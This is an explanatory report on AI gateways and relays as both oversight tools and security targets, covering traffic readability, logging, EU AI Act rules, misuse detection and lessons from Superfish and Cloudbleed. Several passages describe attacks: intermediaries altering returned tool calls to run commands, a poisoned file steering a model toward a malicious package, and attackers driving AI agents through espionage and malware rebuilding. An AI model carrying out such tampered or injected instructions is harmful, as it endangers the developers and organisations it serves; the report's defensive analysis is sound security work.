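# AI gateways as security targets and points of surveillance

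## What an AI gateway is and what passes through it

An AI gateway is a service between AI models and the people or programs that use them. It receives each request, forwards it to a model and passes the answer back, and it can record, change or block what it carries. Organisations install gateways mostly for administrative reasons. A firm whose staff use models from several suppliers wants one place to set spending limits, see who uses what, and cut off people who have left. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists programmers' reasons for using them: key management, lower cost, routing between models, a fallback when one supplier fails, and a single address that hides the differences between suppliers.

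A gateway handles the full text of every prompt and answer, and it holds the secret credentials for the accounts billed for them. Security staff can therefore use it to oversee how an organisation uses AI. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government that gains control of it can see the same information.

Writers differ on what to call AI gateways and how to define them. *Announcing the AI Gateway Working Group* (2026), from Kubernetes, an open-source project for running software across many machines, describes them as infrastructure for enforcing policy on AI traffic, not as a distinct category of product. Security researchers often write "API router" or "relay" (an API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another). Chrystal R. China's IBM explainer, *What is an AI gateway?*, treats the AI gateway as a specialised API gateway, an older kind of intermediary for web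 services. The specialised version also inspects the meaning of prompts and answers, counts tokens (the word fragments that models read and that serve as the unit of billing) and chooses between models.

### The path of one request

Coding assistants produce some of the most revealing traffic. They run on a programmer's computer, send code and questions to a model, and carry out the commands the model sends back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents how its assistant, Claude Code, works behind a gateway. Suppose a programmer asks such an assistant why last night's invoice export failed.

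1. The assistant opens an encrypted connection to the gateway's address and presents a credential that the gateway issued to this one programmer.
2. The gateway decrypts the request. Engineers call this step TLS termination, after transport layer security, the standard encryption of web traffic.
3. The gateway identifies the programmer and applies the company's rules on access and budgets. Some gateways also search the text for personal data or secrets.
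4. The gateway attaches the provider key, the secret credential that identifies the company to the inference provider, meaning the firm whose machines run the model. One key serves all the company's programmers, and none of them needs to hold it.
5. The gateway opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request.
6. The answer arrives in small pieces as the model writes it, and the gateway relays each piece.
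7. The gateway writes a log entry.

A gateway can disrupt a coding assistant by checking or changing the text that passes through it. Anthropic warns operators that Claude Code stalls if a gateway holds an answer back until it is complete, so vetting whole answers before they reach the programmer causes delays. Redacting a request can also break features of the assistant, and Anthropic advises inspecting without modifying. The IBM explainer, by contrast, counts removing personal data among a gateway's normal functions.

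Gateways vary considerably in what they log. Chrystal China describes detailed logs that hold each prompt and output along with its duration and token count. Anthropic offers a gateway that companies host themselves, and its audit entry for a model request records the response status and which provider served the request. When a content filter fires, that gateway records which filter it was but not the matched text.

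The table shows what the invented request and its answer might contain. The gateway can read every line, including the tool call at the end, which is a structured instruction that a model writes and a program carries out.

| Part of the traffic | Invented content | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and session number | Token issued to R. Osei, session 7f31 | Who is working, and when |
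| System prompt | "You assist the billing team. Never touch the live database." | The company's internal rules |
| Question | "Why did last night's invoice export fail?" | What is going wrong at the company |
| Source code | 140 lines of `export.py` | Private code, with its bugs |
| Configuration file | `db_password = "plum-harbor-92"` | A working password |
| Tool definitions | `read_file`, `edit_file`, `run_command` | What the assistant can do on that computer |
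| Returned tool call | `run_command: pip install csv-tools` | What the computer is about to run |

A password can pass through an AI gateway without the user typing it if the assistant reads a configuration file in response to the model's tool call. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the assistant sends the model a list of available tools, the model returns a tool call, and the assistant executes it and sends back the result. Later requests normally repeat the conversation so far, so the password crosses the gateway again with each further question in the session.

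Much of the text that passes through a gateway comes from system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's words. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the monitoring software company Datadog, estimated that system prompts made up 69% of the input tokens in its customers' traffic in March 2026. Datadog found that these prompts contained internal instructions, policy definitions and guidance on tools. Anyone who can read a gateway's traffic can therefore learn how an organisation has built its AI systems as well as what its staff ask them.

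Some things bypass the gateway. The command in the last line of the table runs on the programmer's computer; the gateway receives only the command's text and, once the assistant reports back, its output. Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic for version checks and downloads. A programmer with a private key can also call an inference provider directly, unless the company blocks that route on its network or, as Anthropic explains, uses centrally managed settings to make the gateway the only destination Claude Code accepts.

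### Why encryption does not hide the text

TLS encrypts data using secret keys agreed between the two ends of a connection, so anyone listening in between gets only scrambled bytes. The gateway is one of those ends. The assistant's connection stops there, and the gateway opens a new one to the inference provider with different keys. The gateway therefore holds the whole exchange in memory as readable text for as long as the request lasts, without anyone having to break the encryption. Xie and colleagues call this "the intended behavior of a terminating reverse proxy".

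The assistant checks the server's certificate, a digital document that proves the server's name, but this does not stop the gateway from reading the traffic either. The assistant's settings name the gateway as the destination, so the gateway's certificate is the right one and the check succeeds. By contrast, an ordinary corporate web proxy that does not decrypt traffic reveals to its operator little more than where the data is going and how much there is.

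Traffic can also be readable outside the gateway program. In the production set-ups that Anthropic documents for its self-hosted gateway, another server, such as a load balancer, sits in front of the gateway. That server can decrypt the traffic and pass it to the gateway as plain text over the internal network. Anyone who administers that server, or can listen on that part of the network, can then read the same text as the gateway's operator.

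The assistant also cannot tell whether an answer is the model's own. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model, which would expose any change made to an answer in transit. Some newer designs decrypt only inside an enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that its operator is not meant to be able to read, but ordinary gateways lack this barrier.

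### Who operates the gateway

Every gateway that ends the encrypted connection can read the text, so who can read it besides the inference provider depends on whose gateway it is.

An organisation can host an AI gateway itself, which keeps the provider keys and any logs with its own administrators. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source program for this. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) describes it as a translator that puts requests for more than 100 models into one standard format.

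An organisation can also rent a hosted gateway, which runs on a vendor's machines. An AI security proxy is a product of this sort whose main job is to screen prompts and answers for leaks and attacks. A second company therefore reads all the prompts and answers, and it may also store the customer's provider keys. The customer has a contract with that company but doesn't know the people who have access to the text.

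Gateways for tool calls carry different data from gateways for model requests. Many AI programs reach outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* gives databases, code repositories, the messaging service Slack and companies' internal services as examples of these systems. An MCP gateway receives both the query to a customer database and the records that come back, and it may hold the credentials for the systems it connects to. The invoice example involves no such gateway, because the assistant runs its commands locally. Some products, such as LiteLLM, handle both model requests and tool calls. Wiz points out that a single LiteLLM server can hold keys for every model provider it routes to, and can also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to the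 company's internal services.

An aggregator is a public gateway that offers many companies' models through one account and one address. OpenRouter is an example, and its co-founder Alex Atallah told Datadog that it gives access to hundreds of models through one integration. The customer needs only the aggregator's key, and the aggregator deals with the inference providers. The text of all its customers, who may be otherwise unrelated, passes through its machines.

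Resellers sell access to models they do not run, often at a discount. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that people use resellers for lower prices, convenient payment, or models that are unavailable in their region. They tested 20 services offering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Ten advertised prices below the official ones and ten charged the same or more, so a discount does not reliably identify a reseller. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid services through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify storefronts, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

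Resellers and aggregators differ very little technically, and researchers' samples of "relays" and "routers" can include both. In practice, they differ in what the customer can find out. A reseller's customer usually cannot see where a request goes next, and it may go to another intermediary that also reads it. Wu and colleagues note that if something in the answer looks wrong, the answer may not show which intermediary caused it. Copying leaves even less evidence, since a service can store every conversation and still return correct answers.

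### How common gateways are

No independent body appears to have counted AI gateways. The available figures come from companies that sell security or monitoring products, and each one measures something slightly different.

The most direct figure is from Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns. In March 2026 its data showed LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments. LiteLLM is both a gateway server and a library that a programmer can build into a single program. The figure does not separate the two, so it probably overstates how many organisations run LiteLLM as a gateway. It also leaves out every other gateway product, so it could understate the use of gateways overall. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz finds AI has moved from tool to infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz based its annual survey on hundreds of thousands of cloud environments and called the results lower-bound estimates, not a measure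 of global adoption. The 36% should be read with similar caution, as a share of the environments Wiz can see.

Paganini (2026) reports in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack* that LiteLLM is downloaded more than 95 million times a month. This is a poor guide to the number of users, because automated systems often download a library again each time they build a program. Datadog found that more than 70% of the organisations in its data use three or more models, the situation gateways are designed for, but it does not report what share use a gateway. From these figures, it is fairly safe to say that gateways are common among companies that build software on AI models, but there is not enough evidence to give a percentage.

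### What collects there, and who might misuse it

Four things of value come together in a gateway: live traffic, provider keys, stored logs, and control over what the gateway forwards.

An attacker can read live traffic only while a request is in progress, so they have to keep their access to the gateway to read more. A provider key is a short string that an attacker can copy in a moment and use from anywhere until somebody revokes it. If the operator logs prompts and keeps them, a break-in today exposes last month's prompts, including passwords that nobody knew had been sent.

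Whoever controls the forwarding can alter messages as well as read them. In the invoice example, changing the one returned command would be enough to run something else on the programmer's computer, and Xie and colleagues stress that a coding assistant's tool calls carry the same authority as the developer. Some gateways provide another way to run commands. Anthropic's self-hosted gateway, for example, sends settings to every connected developer's machine, and these can include shell commands. Anthropic compares controlling the gateway's configuration to controlling the system a company uses to manage its staff's devices. An approval prompt limits silent changes, and Claude Code will not sign in to such a gateway at a public internet address.

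Four parties might misuse these assets. An outside attacker must first gain access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a supply-chain compromise, which is an attack through software or a service the victim trusts. The operator, which may be the employer of the people using the gateway, already has access. So does an insider, someone at the operator or the customer who uses legitimate access for personal purposes. A state can break in, or it can use legal powers to make the operator hand over what it holds.

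Which of them to worry about depends on the arrangement, and published threat models differ for that reason. Anthropic's model for a self-hosted gateway treats developers' laptops as untrusted and leaves a compromised gateway host out of scope, because securing that host is the customer's responsibility. Xie and colleagues instead treat the operator as the adversary, who controls the machine, reads its databases and chooses which account serves each request. Each assumption suits its case, because a company that runs its own gateway has to trust its administrators to some extent, while the customer of an unknown reseller has no reason to trust the operator. Logs are the one asset an operator can largely do without. If a gateway never stores prompts, there is no archive to steal, but an attacker who compromises it could still read live text, take the keys or change a command.

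## What central monitoring of AI use makes possible

Without a gateway, programmers hold their own keys, each inference provider's billing page shows only part of a company's AI use, and software on servers may use keys that nobody remembers creating. If a key leaks, or an agent (a program in which a model works through a task by making tool calls) starts deleting files, someone has to identify the account involved before they can stop it. The company could install monitoring software on every computer or rely on each provider's controls, but it would have to keep many sets of rules consistent. A gateway lets it write the rules once and apply them to whichever model or assistant its staff use.

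Some of a gateway's functions need only metadata, such as who sent a request, when, to which model, how long it was and whether it succeeded, while others need the text itself. An ordinary gateway can read the text in both cases, but the operator has no reason to keep the text for a function that uses only metadata.

| Function | What it needs | Full text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying a request to a person or agent | An individual credential, the time, a session number | No |
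| Keeping provider keys off laptops | An individual credential to exchange for the provider key | No |
| Cutting off a model, tool or agent | Its identity | No |
| Removing personal data and secrets | Every prompt, attached file and tool result | Yes |
| Blocking a tool call | The tool's name for a blanket ban, the whole command for anything finer | Usually |
| Reconstructing an incident | Times and identities for the sequence, the text for the cause | Usually, and somebody must have stored it |

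### Functions that run on metadata

In the invoice example, the inference provider receives the company's key, so its bill shows the company's account but not which programmer asked the question. The gateway issued R. Osei's credential, so it can attach Osei's name to the request. Chrystal China describes gateways that use this kind of identification to track request volume, error rates and cost for each user or application. An agent that runs unattended needs its own credential, because if it uses Osei's, its actions appear under Osei's name.

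Products differ in how specifically they identify who is making a connection. Ashley Snyder, in an FAQ for the business software company ServiceNow, explains that its MCP gateway logs every connection attempt with a timestamp and the client's identity. The client may be a platform for running agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, so the log can show which platform called a database without showing which employee started the agent.

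Identification also lets a company keep its provider keys in one place. The gateway adds the key after the request has left the laptop, so someone who steals the laptop gets only a credential that works at the gateway, and an administrator can revoke it without disturbing anyone else. Criminals search for scattered keys. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded and decompiled 1.8 million Android apps to find keys and passwords that developers had left in the code. In several break-ins by the same loose group, the attackers stole a target's AI keys from companies that supplied its business software. One of them then used a stolen key for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations, including a French retail chain.

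That case supports keeping keys in fewer places, though the thieves took these keys from suppliers, and a hosted gateway is one more supplier to steal from. It also suggests a use for a gateway's log, which a company can compare with the provider's bill. If a thief uses a stolen provider key to call the provider directly, the usage will appear on the bill but not in the log. As long as all legitimate traffic passes through the gateway, any billed usage missing from the log is suspect. A company whose keys sit on a hundred laptops has no such log to compare with its bill.

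Cutting off access takes even less information. According to Snyder, an administrator can use ServiceNow's gateway to pause one tool server (the program that gives agents access to a tool such as a database) or all of them at once. Agents that call a paused server get an error message. Nobody has to change any software, and the settings remain in place for when the server is turned back on.

The argument for a fast switch is that attacks with AI are fast. Anthropic describes one intruder who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, attackers used AI agents for nearly all the work and copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic's account doesn't suggest that these attackers were working through their victims' gateways, so a pause there would probably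 not have stopped them. But an agent inside a company could work at a similar pace if it went wrong or an attacker took it over, and the damage might be done before anyone found the right key to disable among several providers' accounts.

A pause at the gateway affects only traffic that has yet to arrive. It does not end a command already running on a programmer's computer or undo one that has finished. An administrator also can't pause one agent without pausing every other agent that shares its credential.

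### Functions that need the text

A gateway has to search everything that goes out in order to remove personal data and secrets. Snyder explains that ServiceNow's administrators switch the search on for each tool server. It looks for patterns such as social security numbers, credit card numbers and other types the organisation has defined. When it finds one, the gateway blocks the entire call and records the block, so the data reaches neither the tool nor any later logs. China describes a milder approach, which removes only the personal data. Both approaches protect the data that the search finds, because an inference provider cannot leak data it never received.

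Patterns work well for data with a fixed format, but the database password in the invoice example, "plum-harbor-92", doesn't have one. A filter might catch it in the configuration file, where the label `db_password` appears beside it, but probably not if Osei pasted the password alone into a question. A customer's illness described in ordinary sentences is even harder to catch. Blocking the whole call would also stop harmless work when an order number looks like a social security number.

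A gateway can block a tool call because the call is only text until the assistant carries it out. An MCP gateway receives each call as a separate message. A gateway for model requests has to find the call in the model's answer and hold back the pieces until the call is complete, which adds some delay. According to Snyder, ServiceNow's gateway first checks whether an administrator has paused the tool server, then whether the client has authenticated, and then, if the option is switched on, searches the call for personal data. Administrators also approve each tool server before agents can use it.

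Approval, pausing and authentication all work without reading the call, so they are easy to run but imprecise. In the invoice example, the tool is `run_command`, and a rule about that name can only allow every command or forbid every command. The gateway must read the command itself to allow `pip install csv-tools` but stop a command that wipes the disk, and it may also need the conversation to judge whether `csv-tools` is sensible to install. Model companies already make such judgments themselves. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has added safeguards to its most capable models that block prohibited requests as they arrive, such as requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

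Stored text is most useful for reconstructing an incident. Suppose `csv-tools` turns out to be a malicious copy of a genuine package. A metadata log would show that Osei's session received an answer at a certain time, but not what the assistant installed. If the gateway also kept tool calls, security staff could search all the company's records for the package's name and find every other affected computer in minutes. If it kept the full conversation, they could also learn that the database password had passed through the same session, and whether a misleading instruction in a file had led the model to suggest the package.

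Vendors use "audit trail" for records that vary widely in detail. Snyder promises a complete one, consisting of "who connected to what, when, and with what outcome", but that is metadata and would not name the package. The logs China describes include prompts and outputs. An operator could keep only the tool calls, although commands sometimes contain passwords. The operator must decide what to keep before an incident, when nobody knows which session will matter. The strongest argument for oversight is therefore also an argument for building the archive that would most attract a thief.

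### What the EU AI Act requires operators to record

The law sometimes requires companies to keep records. The European Union's AI Act has record-keeping rules, but they cover only high-risk AI systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and certain AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A coding assistant that repairs an invoice export would not ordinarily qualify, so the rules apply to a small part of the traffic through a typical gateway.

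Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has been substantially modified, to the developer's monitoring after sale, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the developer to keep those logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control, and other laws, particularly data protection law, can set a different period.

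Article 26 also requires organisations to monitor how the system operates, to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and to report serious incidents immediately. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. A gateway suits several of these tasks because it can stop traffic to a system at once and supply timestamps for an incident report.

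None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where the requirements of Articles 12 and 19, but not Article 26, may be limited for some regulated products because other EU law protects people equally well.

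One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, so developers still have no harmonised standard for which events to log.

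The three articles do not expressly require anyone to store prompts. Article 12 refers to "events" and lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the lawmakers named input data only in that case, it is hard to read the articles as imposing a general duty to keep inputs.

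For systems that work on text, the logs arguably need to include prompts. A recruitment assistant that marks down applicants who mention a disability would look normal in a log of times and token counts, so its developer might conclude that identifying the risk requires a record of prompts. If the system then logs prompts automatically, the six-month minimum covers them. It is less clear whether a gateway's own log counts, because Articles 19 and 26 concern logs that the high-risk system generates, and a company's general gateway may not be part of that system. A company would therefore struggle to use the AI Act to justify archiving every prompt from every employee.

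### Evidence that monitoring catches misuse

The best-documented evidence comes from Anthropic, which can read the requests that reach its Claude models. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and human investigators had found them. The requests were detailed enough for the analysts to extract 13,873 separate actions and match them to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Users of 560 of the accounts had sought help developing malware.

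Anthropic explains part of the method in a report on earlier cases. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check users' inputs and evaluate Claude's responses before or after delivery. Other tools summarise large numbers of conversations to find patterns, and some are designed to limit how much private text the analysts read. The accounts uncovered by this work include one that ran political influence campaigns for several paying clients.

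The text let investigators learn much more. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware and to rebuild the malware whenever they did. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations in the group's planning and operations. A record of times and token counts might have shown only that someone was using a coding tool heavily.

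The study of banned accounts supports this. Attackers who used the chat website, the programming interface or Claude Code had statistically indistinguishable risk scores, so the product someone used did not help identify the dangerous ones. The number of techniques an attacker used correlated only weakly with risk (0.27). The most dangerous attacker in the data, whose espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk attackers used more. Guru and colleagues found that this attacker stood out by linking the steps together so that Claude Code scanned networks, exploited flaws and moved between systems with little human direction. A filter that judges each request separately could easily miss such links. The scores come from Anthropic's formula, and Claude grades one component, though removing that component hardly changed the ranking.

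This evidence doesn't give a detection rate, because Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number for having enough detail, and nobody can count the attackers Anthropic did not notice. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but the analysts accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page also lists outside partners and public sources among the ways it finds misuse, so its view of the traffic doesn't account for all of its detections. The attacker with the stolen AI key continued for about three weeks.

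A model company can compare accounts across many customers, and it employs specialists who study attackers. The attackers it looks for are mostly outsiders who would never send a request through their victims' gateways. A customer's gateway carries traffic from known staff and agents, and the likely problems are leaked data, careless use and manipulated agents. The employer's one advantage is that it knows what normal work looks like. If a programmer on the billing team starts asking for payroll records, the employer can see that this is odd, while Anthropic probably could not.

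Anthropic's record is good evidence that skilled people can find serious misuse when they can read the traffic. It is much weaker evidence that a filter a company buys and leaves running can do the same. In the vendors' own material, Snyder and China describe what gateways can detect or block but give no rates for misses or false alarms. A buyer can get some idea of these rates by sending invented card numbers, passwords and medical notes through the product, counting how many arrive at the other end, and then counting how much ordinary work it blocks. A vendor's detection rate alone is not enough, because a product that blocks everything would also catch every test item.

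### AI use that never reaches the gateway

A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it, and a lot of AI use at work seems to bypass it. *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* (Hale, 2026) reported that two-thirds of workers use tools their employer has not approved, and that workers share sensitive business and customer information with public AI services. Three days later, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools.

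The two articles behind these figures both appeared on the news site TechRadar and may describe the same survey, so they should not count as two confirmations. TechRadar filed the later one under PagerDuty, a company that sells software for handling IT failures, which suggests a commercial source. A bigger problem is that surveys count people rather than requests, so someone who once asked a personal chatbot to polish an email counts the same as someone who pastes in customer files every day. Companies may also be able to see some unapproved use, since a web proxy may record a visit to a chatbot's website even if the AI gateway does not. The surveys make it likely that off-gateway use is common, but they don't measure its share of a company's AI traffic.

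*Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying* (Woollacott, 2026) reports research by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that many workers hide their AI use because they fear managers will conclude that AI can do their jobs. These workers have a reason to avoid a gateway that records their prompts under their names. Stricter monitoring could therefore make the gateway's records less complete, although Deloitte's finding does not establish that this happens.

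Employees can also use AI outside the gateway without trying to hide it. When an employee presses the "summarise" button in a document editor, the request may go from the editor's maker straight to that company's chosen model, bypassing the employer's gateway. A model that runs on the employee's own computer may send nothing over the network. Tools can also run locally, and Snyder states that ServiceNow's gateway does not support tool servers that run on a developer's machine.

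Traffic that a company believes it has covered may still bypass its gateway. Snyder writes in an FAQ that agents never connect directly to a tool server, but explains elsewhere in it that servers using simple API keys do not pass through the gateway the way servers using OAuth (a standard for granting limited, revocable access) do. Administrators can still register and approve an API-key server, so it appears in the company's inventory even though its traffic may escape the checks.

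ServiceNow's product also covers only an agent's calls to outside tools, not its requests to the model. An investigator with only the tool gateway's log could see that an agent had queried a customer database, but would have to look elsewhere for the prompt that led to the query.

A company can estimate some of the AI use that bypasses its gateway by checking other records, such as its network's log of visits to AI websites and its list of software with built-in AI features. Neither record shows when an employee photographs a screen and asks a chatbot about it on a personal phone.

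## What web inspection proxies and cloud access brokers showed

Companies were decrypting and checking their staff's web traffic long before anyone sold an AI gateway. They used inspection proxies, which are devices or services placed between an organisation's computers and the web. Later they added cloud access security brokers (CASBs), products that monitor and control the use of cloud services such as online storage. Both can read traffic much as an AI gateway can, and both have a longer public record of tests, accidents and official warnings than AI gateways do.

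### How a proxy impersonates a website

Before a browser sends anything to a bank's website, it checks that the bank's certificate is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to vouch for websites. This check normally stops the browser from connecting to an impostor. An inspection proxy gets past it by acting as a certificate authority itself, as Durumeric, Ma and colleagues explain in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). Suppose R. Osei, the programmer in the invoice example, opens a bank's website on the company laptop.

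1. Months earlier, the company's administrators installed the proxy's root certificate on the laptop. It makes the browser trust any website certificate signed with the matching private key, which the proxy holds.
2. The browser asks for the bank's website, and the proxy answers in the bank's place.
3. The proxy creates a certificate in the bank's name, signs it with its private key and sends it to the browser, which accepts it.
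4. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, to the real bank, and should check the bank's own certificate.
5. The proxy decrypts what arrives from either side, searches it, encrypts it again and passes it on.

Osei would have to inspect the certificate by hand to notice. Some websites limited which keys browsers should accept, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped that check when the certificate came from a locally installed root.

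The same private key works for every website, so a thief who copies it can impersonate any site to any laptop that trusts the proxy. The browser also cannot verify whether the proxy checked the bank's certificate in step 4.

### Superfish and the shared signing key

The best-known failure of this kind involved advertising software. In September 2014 Lenovo began selling some PCs with Superfish VisualDiscovery preinstalled, according to *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing* (2015), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Superfish intercepted web traffic to show targeted advertisements. To do this on encrypted websites, it installed a root certificate and ran an inspection proxy on the laptop itself.

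The laptops shared the same root certificate, and the software contained its private key. A password protected the key, but Security Affairs' *Superfish adware in the Lenovo laptops is a threat to the users* reports that the security researcher Robert Graham found the password in 10 seconds by trying likely words. The password was "komodia", the name of the company that made the interception component. Graham wrote that he could now intercept the encrypted traffic of Lenovo owners near him on a café's wifi. He did not need to break into their laptops, because the key from one copy of the program worked against all of them.

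GCVE (2015), a public catalogue of software flaws, lists other products with Komodia's software that used the same private key across different customers' installations, including the parental-control program Qustodio and the staff-monitoring program StaffCop. The Register (2015) reported a claim that Komodia's proxy also converted self-signed certificates, which anyone can make, into ones the browser accepted, in which case an attacker would not need the private key.

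Lenovo's technology chief at first insisted that the software was safe. The company later stopped installing it and released a removal tool. US-CERT warned that uninstalling the program left the root certificate behind, so attackers could still impersonate websites to the computer's owner.

### How much security interception cost

Durumeric and colleagues studied how common interception was and what it did to the connections. Websites cannot see a proxy directly, so the team looked for mismatches between the browser's reported name and the encryption methods offered. A browser reports its name and version to each website, and it opens every encrypted connection with a distinctive list of the encryption methods and options it supports. An inspection proxy usually passes on the browser's name but connects to the website using its own software, which sends its own list. If the name is Firefox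 and the list includes a method that Firefox has never supported, some other program made the connection.

The team applied this test to 7.75 billion connections in 2015 and 2016. The connections came from Mozilla's update servers for Firefox, a set of popular shopping websites, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of other firms' websites. The team then graded the security of each intercepted connection and compared it with what the visitor's browser would have achieved alone.

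| Where the team measured | Connections intercepted | Share of those made less secure | Share of those severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Shopping websites | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

"Severely broken" means that an attacker on the network route could intercept and decrypt the connection. The shares for reduced security in the paper's introduction (97%, 32% and 54%) are higher than those in its detailed results.

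The interception rates are estimates. The test misses a proxy that copies the browser's list, and a bot that gives a false browser name looks like an intercepted visitor. Bots heavily inflated the first count from the Cloudflare data, which was 31%, so the team restricted its analysis to large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users.

Antivirus programs on personal computers did much of the intercepting, but corporate appliances weakened security more. Among the shopping-site connections that carried an appliance's identifying header, 62.3% became less secure and 58.1% were severely broken, while only 0.9% became more secure. A proxy can improve security when it is more up to date than the browser behind it, and 14.0% of the intercepted Cloudflare connections became more secure.

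Tests of twelve corporate appliances help to explain the result. With their default settings, eleven weakened connections and five had severe flaws. Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway did not check website certificates at all, so a laptop behind it would have accepted a fake bank site as the real one. Administrators who wanted better settings on Cisco's appliance could choose encryption methods only by typing them into an undocumented text box with no list of options.

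Durumeric and colleagues looked for weaknesses, not attacks, so their study doesn't show how often anyone exploited a broken connection. Their percentages are also a poor guide to today's products, because the measurements date from 2015 and 2016 and some manufacturers have since fixed theirs. But a proxy that fails to check certificates would be as dangerous now as it was then.

### Official warnings about interception

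In March 2017 US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, issued a public warning based on these findings. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* explains that a laptop can verify only its connection to the proxy and must rely on the proxy for everything beyond it. The proxy's connection to the website may be weak even when the laptop's connection to the proxy is strong, and the user will see no sign of it. US-CERT advised organisations to test their products with badssl.com, a website that offers deliberately faulty certificates. If a laptop refuses one of the test pages over a direct connection, it should also refuse it through the proxy.

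The network equipment maker F5 (2017) replied the next month that its BIG-IP product avoided nearly all of the risks when properly configured. F5 explained that the customer's settings determined whether the product checked certificates at all. Several of the manufacturers that Durumeric and colleagues contacted took a similar position and said they would not change their default settings. That leaves customers responsible for secure configuration, though they may never learn that the defaults are weak.

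In November 2019, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection*, a short document that explains some of the risks of inspection and discusses ways to reduce them. In *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019), CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, encouraged administrators to read both the NSA document and its own alert on the subject.

The problem US-CERT described grows when traffic passes through more than one intermediary. A prompt may pass through the company's inspection proxy and then a hosted gateway before it reaches the inference provider. Each of them decrypts the prompt, and the laptop can verify only its connection to the proxy.

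### Cloudbleed

Cloudflare's 2017 leak shows how one bug in a shared intermediary can expose customers who did nothing wrong. Website owners hire Cloudflare to deliver their pages quickly and block attacks, and its servers decrypt visitors' traffic on the owners' behalf. Visitors need no special root certificate, because the owner has authorised Cloudflare to answer for the site. In this respect, a hosted AI gateway is more like Cloudflare than like an inspection proxy.

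Some of Cloudflare's services edit web pages on the way to the visitor, for example to hide email addresses from programs that collect them for spam. Cloudflare (2017) described how a bug in this process leaked customers' traffic. A program called a parser read each page from the server's memory, character by character, and was supposed to stop when its position exactly equalled the end of the page. If a page finished with a broken tag such as `<script type=`, the parser could step one place past the end, miss the stopping point and keep reading. The memory beyond the page contained pieces of other customers' traffic, which the parser added to the page it was sending out.

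The mistake had been in the old parser for years without leaking anything. It became dangerous when Cloudflare began moving to a new parser, because the move changed how the servers passed pages to the old one. The engineers had spent hours checking the new parser for security problems.

Cloudflare's *Quantifying the Impact of "Cloudbleed"* (2017) estimates that the bug leaked data 1,242,071 times between 22 September 2016 and 18 February 2017. Only 6,457 websites had the combination of a broken page and certain settings that could trigger it. But the leaked data belonged to whichever customers had traffic in the neighbouring memory, and none of their own settings would have prevented the leak. More than half of the triggering requests came from search engines, which stored copies of the pages. Cloudflare had more than 80,000 of these copies removed.

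Accounts differ on how sensitive the data was. Tavis Ormandy, the Google researcher who discovered the leak, described private messages from dating sites, hotel bookings and data from an online password manager (Hackett, 2017, *CloudFlare Leaked Sensitive Data Across the Internet For Months*). Cloudflare analysed a sample of thousands of stored pages and found many internal headers and cookies (small pieces of data that can keep a user logged in), but no passwords, card numbers or health records. Both accounts can be right, because a sample can easily miss rare items. Cloudflare saw data from about 150 customers in all the copies it removed.

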